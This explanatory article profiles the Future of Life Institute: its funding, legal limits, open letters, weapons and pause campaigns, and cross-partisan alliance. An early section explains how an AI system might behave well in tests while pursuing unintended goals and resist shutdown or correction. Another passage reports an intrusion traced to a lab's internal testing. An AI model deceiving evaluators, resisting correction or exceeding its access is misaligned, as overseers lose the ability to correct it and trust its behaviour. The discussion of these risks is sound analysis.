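# The Future of Life Institute's campaign on existential risk and its alliances across American politics

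## What the Future of Life Institute is and how it is funded

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, above all from advanced artificial intelligence. Five people founded it in March 2014: Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, a research scientist at the AI laboratory DeepMind; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. The same five people make up its board today, with Tegmark as chair, and Aguirre runs the institute as president and chief executive. Many people first heard of FLI in 2023, when it published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months.

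FLI has its headquarters in Campbell, California, and other offices in Washington, Brussels and London. It employs more than 35 people full time, according to *Statement*, a comment on the midterm elections by its head of US policy (Kleinman, 2026). FLI's staff list, *Our people*, has 20 of its 38 names under policy. The policy staff include a labor outreach and coalition builder and a chief state affairs officer, and another department has a liaison to American religious groups. FLI describes itself as a think tank, but these jobs seem more typical of a campaign.

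The institute's description of its purpose has shifted in the same direction. The notes to its *Financial Statements* for 2025 still describe it as supporting research, developing "optimistic visions of the future" and giving grants to scientists working on beneficial AI. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* gives the mission as "to advocate for a human future" and puts regulation of AI companies near the top.

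### The risk the institute was set up to reduce

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The latter includes futures where people survive but never regain control of their own affairs. FLI works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology, but its main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. One possible route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI, which may then do the same.

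The argument that superintelligence could escape human control starts from how developers make AI. They train a modern system on data and rewards and then test it, rather than writing its goals line by line. A system can behave well in tests while having learned something other than what its developers meant. If it pursues almost any goal over a long period, it will get further if nobody switches it off or alters it, and if it commands more money and computing power. It therefore has a reason to resist correction, even without malice or consciousness. People can catch and fix a weak system that acts this way, but they may fail with one that plans, persuades and breaks into computers better than they do. Recursive self-improvement shortens the time between a system that people can correct and one that they cannot. Aguirre's study *Control Inversion* concludes that companies and governments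 racing for such systems would lose power to them. The institute thinks the danger is close, and in June 2026 it warned of "a runaway to superintelligence".

Most of the people FLI now wants to reach became concerned about AI because of harms it already causes, such as injury to children, job loss, discrimination and fraud. When asked whether it cares about these harms, the institute answers that they lie on a single path from today's chatbots to catastrophe. A reader can accept that today's chatbots cause harm but doubt that this leads to catastrophe, and much of the later dispute about the alliance is over how many of its members hold that view.

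### Where the money came from

FLI was small for its first seven years. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 for research on keeping AI safe, and about $7 million went to 37 projects in the first round of grants. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which compiles the charity's annual tax returns, shows no single receipt of $10 million. Contributions came to $2.1 million in 2015 and $10.4 million over the four years to 2018, so Musk presumably paid in installments or gave part of the money by another route.

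Some of FLI's other early money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Many of its members rank AI among the gravest threats. Open Philanthropy is a foundation close to the movement, and its *Future of Life Institute* lists general-support grants of between $100,000 and $250,000 a year from 2017 to 2020. EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, puts the foundation's total at $1.9 million. FLI today denies any affiliation with effective altruism or with longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. The denial is fair as far as funding goes, because those grants are tiny next to what FLI received in 2021.

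That year Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the institute crypto holdings that InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* values at $665.8 million. FLI never had that much to spend, though people often quote the figure as the size of its fortune. Its tax filings record losses of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021 and another $90.0 million in 2022. If all of those losses came from Buterin's gift, about $452 million of it was left. Even this is probably too high, because net assets fell by about another $61 million in 2022 that appears in neither income nor expenses. Unrealized investment losses show up this way in such returns.

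The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from those filings up to 2024 and from the institute's audited accounts for 2025.

| Year | Contributions received | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 2020 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 2021 | 670.5 | 16.1 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | 379.0 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 16.3 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 17.4 | 5.1 |
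| 2025 | 45.2 | 46.2 | 4.3 |

In 2022, FLI spent $379 million, including about $2 million on salaries, and ended the year with almost nothing on its own books. Yet it still says it lives off an endowment from Buterin's gift. According to its 2025 accounts, all but about $37,000 of that year's $45.2 million in contributions came from one related organization, the Lightcone Foundation, on whose board Aguirre sits. FLI therefore most likely moved most of the fortune to affiliates in 2022 and now draws on it through yearly grants. If so, the $5.7 million in assets on its own balance sheet is a poor guide to how long it can keep operating.

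Aguirre also sits on the boards of several sister organizations, including the Future of Life Foundation, which starts new organizations, and the Windfall Trust, which grew out of an FLI project on policy responses to AI. Money and staff costs pass between some of them. In 2024, for instance, Tegmark received $457,840 from related organizations and no pay from FLI.

### What it spends, and who decides

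FLI spent more than two and a half times as much in 2025 as in 2024. The largest part, $26.7 million or 58 percent, went to other charities as grants. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* divides the rest into $6.5 million for contractors and professional fees, $5.8 million for media and outreach, $5.0 million for staff, $1.7 million for events and travel, and about half a million for the office and everything else. FLI funds advocacy and public outreach as well as research, so an organization in the alliance that shares FLI's demands may also receive its money. The two facts need to be checked separately for each organization.

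The institute refuses donations from large technology companies, companies trying to build AI with general human-level abilities, and governments. It names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI among those it would turn down, although Musk funded its first research program. The institute says Buterin has no say in its decisions. Tallinn, who has been a donor and a director from the start, has one of five votes and is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors.

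Opponents of the campaign charge that wealthy donors steer AI policy through groups like FLI. FLI's accounts lend this charge some support, though in an unusual form. FLI has received more than 1,800 donations since its founding, but it does not depend on small donors and has no dues-paying members. By its own account, it does not need to please Buterin either, because he gave without conditions and cannot take the money back. Its board of five founders therefore controls a very large sum and is independent of both AI companies and everyone else, since no outsider can cut off its funding.

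### What US law lets a charity do

FLI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the law limits its political activity. A charity may not support or oppose any candidate for public office. It may lobby, which in tax law means trying to influence particular legislation, but lobbying must not become a "substantial part" of its work. Because the threshold for "substantial" is unclear, Congress also offers charities a fixed scale. A charity that chooses it may spend 20 percent of its first $500,000 on lobbying and smaller shares of any further spending, up to $1 million a year. It may use no more than a quarter of its allowance to urge the public to contact legislators. Any charity that spends $17 million or more a year reaches the $1 million ceiling, so for one with FLI's 2025 budget the limit would be about 2 percent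 of spending.

The law does not limit spending on public education, and it defines lobbying narrowly. An advertisement generally counts as lobbying the public only if it refers to specific legislation, expresses a view on it and includes a call to action. An advertisement saying that the country should regulate AI meets none of these conditions. In February 2026, FLI started an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million, beginning in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). If FLI spent the full budget, the campaign would cost more than all the institute's media and outreach in 2025.

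The ban on supporting candidates is harder to comply with in an election year. A charity may say that officials disagree with the public on AI, but not in a way that amounts to advice on how to vote. The tax authority judges this case by case, considering factors such as timing and whether the message mentions an election. On November 5, 2026, two days after the polls closed, Kleinman praised voters for having "embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI".

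FLI spends little on direct federal lobbying. Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*, a summary of mandatory lobbying reports, shows that the institute hired the law firm Dentons and puts the total at about $450,000 through March 2026, roughly 1 percent of what FLI spent in 2025 alone. FLI's earlier filings, which ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* indexes by bill, mostly concern federal budgets and science funding in the early 2020s, including the bill that became the CHIPS and Science Act. These federal reports leave out lobbying in state capitals, where much of the fight over AI law takes place.

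FLI may have a separate lobbying arm, but the evidence is unclear. Many charities set up a sister organization under section 501(c)(4). These organizations may lobby without limit and do some election work, as long as elections are not their main business. Gifts to them are not tax-deductible, and they need not name their donors publicly. FLI's auditors list a related body called Future of Life Action and Research, with Aguirre on its board. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute* calls it a 501(c)(4) advocacy arm, which fits its name, but the site's automated check marked the claim unverifiable. At the end of 2025, Future of Life Action and Research owed the institute $2,883 for shared costs, which hardly suggests a large joint operation at that date, though it could have had its own money.

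### Preemption, super PACs and two kinds of agreement

Preemption is when a federal law overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. In its mild form, Congress sets a minimum that states may exceed, while in its strong form the federal rule is also the maximum. Congress can also forbid states to regulate something without setting a federal rule. These differences matter in practice for AI because states have passed laws while Congress has mostly debated. CNBC compared the main political groups that spend on AI and found that they all accept some guardrails but differ most over whether a single federal standard should displace state law.

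Much of that spending goes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. A charity such as FLI cannot fund one, but AI companies and their investors can and do. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* reports that two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, set up opposing super PACs for candidates who favor stricter rules. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) links three super PACs to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) of which Carson is a leader. In April 2026 it had more than $50 million in cash, and its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million. Newspapers sometimes treat these groups and FLI as one "AI safety" lobby. They want some of the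 same laws, but FLI, unlike Public First Action, refuses Anthropic's money.

Public First Action is bipartisan in the usual Washington sense. It works through both parties, with a super PAC aimed at Republican races. A bipartisan bill has sponsors from both parties who have agreed on a text and will have to defend each clause to their colleagues. FLI has mostly built a cross-partisan alliance, in which people with opposed ideologies back the same demand. Such an alliance need not include party leaders or anyone who holds office. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, can both sign a page that calls for a ban on superintelligence without settling who would enforce it or what should happen to workers in the meantime. This makes the alliance much easier to assemble than a majority in Congress, but it can grow very large without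 gaining any votes there.

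## Open letters and expert advice to governments, 2015 to 2024

For its first ten years the institute relied mainly on the standing of scientists. It brought well-known researchers together, usually in private, published a short text they could all sign, and then took the argument to officials. Biologists had set a precedent in the 1970s by halting some experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms) because they feared making something dangerous. In 1975 they met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, and agreed on rules for continuing the work. The institute later held a conference there, and it cited the biologists when people said that no field would ever pause.

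### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

The first gathering took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5, 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) describes a meeting of leading AI builders from companies and universities with experts in economics, law and ethics. The institute kept the press out, and nobody could repeat a participant's remarks without permission.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), followed within a week. Its signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and attached a document with examples of such research. They did not ask companies to stop any work or governments to pass laws, and they mentioned "pitfalls" but not extinction, so almost anyone in the field could agree with the letter. It now has 11,251 signatures, including those of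 DeepMind's three founders, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Ilya Sutskever, who soon afterwards co-founded OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, also signed. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, listed 13 news outlets that had already covered the letter. Musk's gift for safety research came a few days later.

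At FLI's Asilomar conference in January 2017, AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers drew up 23 principles on research, ethics and longer-term issues. Research leaders at Google DeepMind, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI endorsed them. The principles gave FLI a text that legislators could adopt, and in August 2018 the California legislature endorsed them unanimously. Kevin Kiley, the Republican assemblyman who led the resolution, said the endorsement would reinforce the state's "competitive edge" in AI. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) calls the vote historic but concedes that the principles created no enforceable rules, which probably helps explain the unanimous vote. Five years later, the California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) recited all 23 principles again.

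### The campaign against autonomous weapons

FLI first called for a ban in July 2015, in an open letter on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. A quadcopter that hunts down people who match a description would count, but a remotely piloted drone would not. The signatories' main argument was that low costs would help these weapons spread. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous ones need no rare materials, so once one major power built them the rest would follow, and cheap copies would reach terrorists and dictators. They wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", and pointed out that chemists and biologists had supported treaties against weapons made from their own sciences. Nearly 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed, along with more than 17,000 other people.

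Founders of AI and robotics companies sent the United Nations a similar appeal about autonomous weapons in 2017. One of its organizers, the Australian AI professor Toby Walsh, said in an announcement carried by the Future of Life Institute that the 2015 letter had helped push the issue up the UN agenda and start formal talks. His claim is only partly convincing, because governments had taken up the subject in 2013, before FLI existed, though they did replace their informal meetings with a formal group of experts in the two years after the letter. In 2018 FLI collected signatures for a pledge to take no part in making or using such weapons. Common Dreams (2018) reported that more than 160 companies and groups and 2,400 individuals signed.

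The campaign has since won over most governments, but there is still no treaty. In September 2026 FLI co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the Red Cross and others, where ministers called for treaty negotiations to begin in November. The negotiations would have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. When the members met in Geneva that month, about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

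On November 21 the conference asked its group of experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the states put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. The Swiss chair called the result a significant step. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Tegmark's complaint that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Some observers now want a new process outside the convention. This would get around the Russian and American veto, but a treaty would restrain these weapons much less if their main producers did not join.

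### The pause letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on March 14, 2023. Eight days later FLI published a letter that called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly. The demand applied to the handful of companies that could train such a model. Existing products could stay on the market and other AI research could continue.

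The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) says that laboratories were racing to build systems that their own engineers could not understand, predict or reliably control. It asks whether people should let machines flood the media with falsehoods, and whether they should automate every job, build minds that might replace them, or risk losing control of civilization. It says that "unelected tech leaders" must not make these decisions. OpenAI had recently written that independent review of future systems might become important "at some point", and the letter replies that this point had come.

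During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would enforce and which should make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard of proof for a criminal conviction, and nobody had a method for meeting it with a large AI model within six months, or has found one since. For governments, the letter proposed new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, audits, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. The press paid most attention to the pause, but FLI spent the following years working on some of these proposals for governments.

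FLI's staff wrote the text after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. Because someone shared the letter on social media before the planned release, pranksters could add false names, and FLI had to tighten its checks. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch. The total was 27,565 by early May and is now 31,810.

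People signed the letter for different reasons, and they did not all agree on the pause it proposed. Musk feared for humanity's survival and predicted that the leading developers would ignore the warning. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who thinks the abilities of current AI are overrated, was more worried about propaganda, and said that the letter was imperfect but had the right spirit. Emad Mostaque signed although he ran an AI company, Stability AI, and doubted that a six-month pause was the best idea. Bengio endorsed the pause. Three researchers whose work the letter cited, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, rejected it because they thought it drew attention away from harms already under way.

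*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also cared about those harms and had supported rules against them. To people who feared that rivals abroad would catch up, FLI replied that six months was too short for that, and that nobody wins by building a system that nobody can control. The claim that six months was too short for rivals to catch up is hard to reconcile with the rest of the letter, because a pause that short would also be too short to build regulators and a system of audits. FLI admitted that this work would take longer than six months, but hoped that the pause would create the political will to do it.

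No major company agreed to pause. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to doing so, Mollman reported that week in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (2023). In April Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an audience at MIT that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" and that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 (SiliconANGLE, 2023). In May he told the Senate that OpenAI had no plans to start on GPT-5 within six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023).

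If Altman's account was accurate, OpenAI did part of what the letter asked, for its own reasons. But outsiders could not verify his account, and OpenAI's choice did not bind its competitors. Gizmodo (2023) concluded that the supposed pause was "more like a firing gun". Google was already building its Gemini models, Meta and Amazon were putting more money into AI, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

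The 2023 pause letter failed partly because most of its signatories could not halt the work themselves, unlike the biologists who called for a halt to their own recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. Hassabis, LeCun, Sutskever and Huang, who had all signed in 2015, were missing from FLI's list of prominent signatories, and the Google DeepMind employees who signed were research scientists. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune noted that Altman and many other industry leaders who had not signed the pause letter signed this statement. They were willing to acknowledge that their products might be extremely dangerous in a text that did not ask them to act on the danger.

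Six months after the letter, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies, which he thought were caught in a "race to the bottom". By then the institute was judging the letter by its effect on politics. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) says the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", and lists a stronger draft law in Europe, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls showing public concern. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) says the organizers failed to get a pause but made it normal to voice deep fears about AI.

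The second claim is easier to accept than the first. ChatGPT had reached a mass public a few months before the letter, GPT-4 had just come out, and Congress would surely have held hearings on both even without the letter. The letter probably changed what respectable people felt able to say at those hearings.

### From letters to legislation in Washington

In the fall of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader of the Senate, held a series of closed meetings on AI, which he called Insight Forums, with the Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich. Tegmark attended the second, on innovation, on October 24, as did the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, one of the loudest opponents of AI regulation. The invitation gave FLI direct access to the senators who were supposed to be preparing legislation, though Tegmark was one of about twenty guests.

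The next day FLI and Encode Justice, a youth organization that had campaigned against biased algorithms, wrote to those four senators and four members of the House to ask for a tiered federal licensing regime, in which scrutiny rises with the risk. Under licensing, a company must show a regulator that a product is safe before releasing it, instead of the public having to show that it is dangerous. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023) covers general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrower systems, with the strictest tests for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would look for discrimination and manipulation as well as for loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. The developer would also have to show that the benefits outweighed the risks.

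The model was a proposal that Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had published that September. They wanted an independent body to license developers of advanced general-purpose models and of AI for sensitive purposes such as facial recognition. FLI and Encode Justice compared the regulator they proposed to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, but their plan was much closer to how the United States approves new medicines. The highway agency does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency investigates defects afterwards.

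The letter also differed from the pause in what it would restrict. It would have kept an unproven system off the market but did not explicitly bar training one, even though, on FLI's own theory, a sufficiently capable system could be dangerous before its release. Focusing on release gave FLI a demand that people with quite different worries could share. The two groups wrote that legislators should reject "the false choice" between present harms and future catastrophe, because one license could deal with both. FLI later made much the same case to unions and churches.

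Five days after the letter, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. This requirement resembled the tracking of computing power that FLI had asked for in March, though officials had been working on the order for months with advice from many experts. The order did not require a license, and the Senate group's report of May 2024 did not propose one either. The report recommended $32 billion a year for AI research and left committees to write any laws.

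By then the proposals with a chance of passing were much smaller. The Biden administration had set up a US AI Safety Institute within NIST, the federal standards agency, to develop tests and guidelines for AI. No statute established the institute, so a later administration could change or close it at will. The Future of AI Innovation Act, backed by three Democratic and three Republican senators, would have written it into law. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* describes a letter from more than 45 organizations supporting the bill but does not name FLI among them.

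FLI was one of eleven organizations that signed a letter of November 21, 2024, to the leaders of both parties in Congress. The others included a software industry association, a Catholic social justice lobby and the Open Markets Institute, an antitrust group. They asked Congress to use its last weeks to pass AI bills that committees had already approved, including the bill on the Safety Institute and others that would have given researchers access to computing power and set rules for the government's own use of AI. The letter mentioned "misaligned autonomous AI agents" as a threat, but none of the bills would have stopped a company from building one. A year and a half after calling for a halt to the largest training runs, FLI was asking for some of the least controversial AI legislation in Congress. Congress passed none of the bills before the session ended.

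### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, was the closest any American legislature came in these years to regulating catastrophic risk. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire outside auditors, and refrain from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules.

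FLI supported the bill but did not lead the campaign for it. The bill's official sponsors were Encode Justice and the political arms of two other nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety and the Economic Security Project. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited scientists in the field, argued for it, and so did Musk. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. After amendments, Anthropic came to think the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

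Both houses passed the bill by large margins in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, against the advice of some of the field's best-known scientists. He wrote that a law based on the size of a model could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. Supporters could reply that new dangers would probably appear first in the largest models. Aguirre blamed the veto on the companies' lobbying.

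### The European Union's AI Act

FLI had more success in Brussels. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by intended purpose. Software for screening job applicants, for example, would count as high-risk, and its provider would have to meet strict requirements. Large language models have no single intended purpose, so the draft largely did not cover them. If a small company built a hiring tool on one, the legal duties would fall on that company, even though it could neither inspect nor repair the model.

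FLI pointed this out in its comments to the Commission in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and argued that the developers of general-purpose systems should have duties of their own. It opened an office in Brussels, made the same argument to members of the European Parliament, and set up a website and newsletter on the Act that many people outside the institute came to use as a reference. Unlike an open letter, this advice dealt with specific articles of the Act over several years.

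Later drafts came closer to FLI's position. National governments added provisions on general-purpose AI during 2022, and the Parliament added duties for the underlying models to its version in June 2023. Late that year France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct, but the final law kept the rules. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^25 computing operations must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

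Accounts of FLI's history often credit it with getting general-purpose AI into the Act. The timing partly supports them, since FLI pointed out the gap when few others were paying attention to it. The best direct evidence is from April 2023, when twelve members of the Parliament who were working on the Act published a response to the pause letter. They called some of its claims alarmist but agreed with its core message that powerful AI needed political attention, and they promised rules for it in the Act. Their response shows that legislators were listening to FLI, but not that the law would have been different without it. By 2023 ChatGPT had made the gap obvious, and other nonprofits and several governments also wanted to close it. FLI was probably one of the more important early advocates, but not the decisive one.

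### Why the institute changed its method

The European case shows when expert advice works. The Commission had already decided to legislate, officials needed to know what to put in the text, and FLI could tell them. In Washington, nobody with the power to pass a law had decided to do so. A letter from eminent scientists could get FLI invited to a Senate forum, but a senator would lose nothing by ignoring the advice. Ignoring the companies was riskier, since they had money, jobs in many districts and products that voters liked.

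The gains FLI and like-minded groups made in Washington also depended on who was in office. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back as president. In June his administration renamed the Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission closer to industry's. Most of the advisers FLI had spent two years cultivating were out of government. To influence a Republican administration and Congress, FLI needed people whom Republicans had reason to fear or please, and very few of the professors on its lists fit that description.

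## The institute's case for uniting left and right, and how it built the alliance

FLI's leaders have explained in interviews and press releases why they sought allies on both sides of American politics. Roughly, they argue that no AI company will stop on its own, because each expects its rivals to carry on. They say the companies can outspend any single group that opposes them, and that neither political party will reliably stand up to them. But they also say that people who disagree about almost everything else want humans to stay in control of machines, and that if enough of them make the same demand, politicians will find it hard to dismiss as the other side's cause.

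### Testing the argument

Tegmark and Aguirre give different reasons why AI companies will not stop. Tegmark told The Guardian in 2023 that many executives privately wanted a pause but that "no company can pause alone". Aguirre puts more weight on money. He told Cardinal & Pine (2026), a North Carolina news site, that AI companies are promising investors a way to replace much of the workforce, and that nothing else explains such huge investments. The difference matters for strategy because companies should welcome a rule that binds them all if they are caught in a race, but fight it if they profit from that race.

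Recent events give Tegmark's version some support. In July 2026 OpenAI traced an intrusion at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to its own internal testing. According to Fortune (2026), the incident alarmed people inside the leading laboratories, which wanted the government to step in. Experts explained that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. No leading company has come close to halting its largest training runs for a year while its competitors carried on, a step that would refute both Tegmark and Aguirre.

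The claim about money is easier to check. The newsletter article *The Influence Machine* reports that technology companies with major AI operations spent more than $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025. It adds that Leading the Future, an industry-backed super PAC, had $140 million, most of it unspent, while political committees on the safety side had disclosed about $5.5 million in spending. The lobbying figure presumably includes taxes, antitrust and other issues, so it overstates what these companies spend on AI rules.

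The gap in election money has also narrowed, though the companies can still outspend any one opponent. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group had raised more than that amount by the end of June 2026. About a quarter of the money came from Anthropic. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes a New York primary in which groups with AI money spent over $15 million, some supporting and others opposing Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-sponsored an AI safety law. Bores lost the primary.

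FLI's distrust of both parties comes partly from experience. A Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047, and a Republican president revoked Biden's executive order. When Kleinman praised the midterm results, he sorted candidates by whether they had taken Silicon Valley's money and didn't mention their party. In Nguyen's (2026) *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, Aguirre told The Verge that, apart from humanity as a whole, only the US government could have restrained the companies, and that it now backed them. His claim is also a forecast, and it would be proved wrong if a party used its majority in Congress to impose binding limits on the largest AI companies. It fits Washington better than the states, where legislatures under both parties have passed AI laws.

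The argument depends mostly on the belief that political opponents share an interest in human control of AI. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was "the only issue" on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing. He was exaggerating, since populists on the left and right have opposed the same trade agreements, but all four do want tighter control of AI. They may mean different things by control, though, because workers, parents, churches and national governments could each claim to be the humans in charge and will not always agree.

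They need not share FLI's main fear either. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, after job losses and the effect on human relationships. So people can sign the same demand for different reasons. A bill that gave part of the alliance what it wanted at the expense of the rest would show how much its members agree. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects that the very broad alliance that fought a ban on state AI laws in 2025 would not hold together. He thinks it is good at blocking things but has "less substantive consensus", and that most of its members would never give up state laws in return for narrow rules on AI safety.

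A demand from both sides is harder to call partisan, but its opponents can attack it in other ways. FLI's critics in the White House and Silicon Valley call its work "doomerism" that will slow innovation and help China, and they can make that complaint no matter who signs. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, makes a more modest case for the alliance that seems stronger. She told Nguyen that her union can put only so much pressure on legislators over child safety, but that legislators start to worry when other unions, religious groups and some people from the other side make the same demand. That could happen even if the allies agreed on little else.

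In *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026), Tegmark said in September 2026 that Washington was finally taking the risks seriously. He spoke after a bipartisan Senate briefing and FLI's Pro-Human Assembly, which featured both Sanders and Bannon. But Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, called it "far from settled" whether such alliances between left and right would change policy.

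### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI's first large public test of the new approach was the Statement on Superintelligence, which it published on October 22, 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

Both conditions have to hold, so the ban would continue if scientists were satisfied but the public still objected. The 2023 pause letter had no such requirement for public consent and dealt mainly with safety, which few people outside the field can judge. A pastor or a union leader may have no opinion on whether engineers can control a given system, but can reasonably claim a say in whether the public consents to it. The new demand had no end date, which made it more radical than the pause, but it was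 also easier to sign because it left every existing product alone.

FLI did not say who would measure scientific consensus, how much public support would count as strong, or who would enforce the ban. Its definition of superintelligence also varied. The short introduction that FLI published with the statement, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most cognitive tasks". (FLI's website now dates the release to March 2026, but Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) confirms the October date.) The difference matters because a ban on AI that outperforms all humans on most tasks would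 take effect much earlier.

The signatories interpreted the sentence differently. Tegmark said experts wanted to "ban" superintelligence. Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Bengio wrote about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", so he seems to expect someone will eventually build it. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called building it immoral and "completely unnecessary". If the two conditions were ever met, Bengio and Moore would probably disagree about whether to build it.

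For the moment they could sign together, and a wide range of other people joined them. The political figures ranged from Bannon and Beck, a conservative broadcaster, to Susan Rice. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, also signed. So did Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson and five Nobel laureates. Within weeks the Center for AI Safety put the number of signatures above 50,000, well beyond what the pause letter has collected in more than three years. Unlike most professors, many of the people at the top of the list had large audiences.

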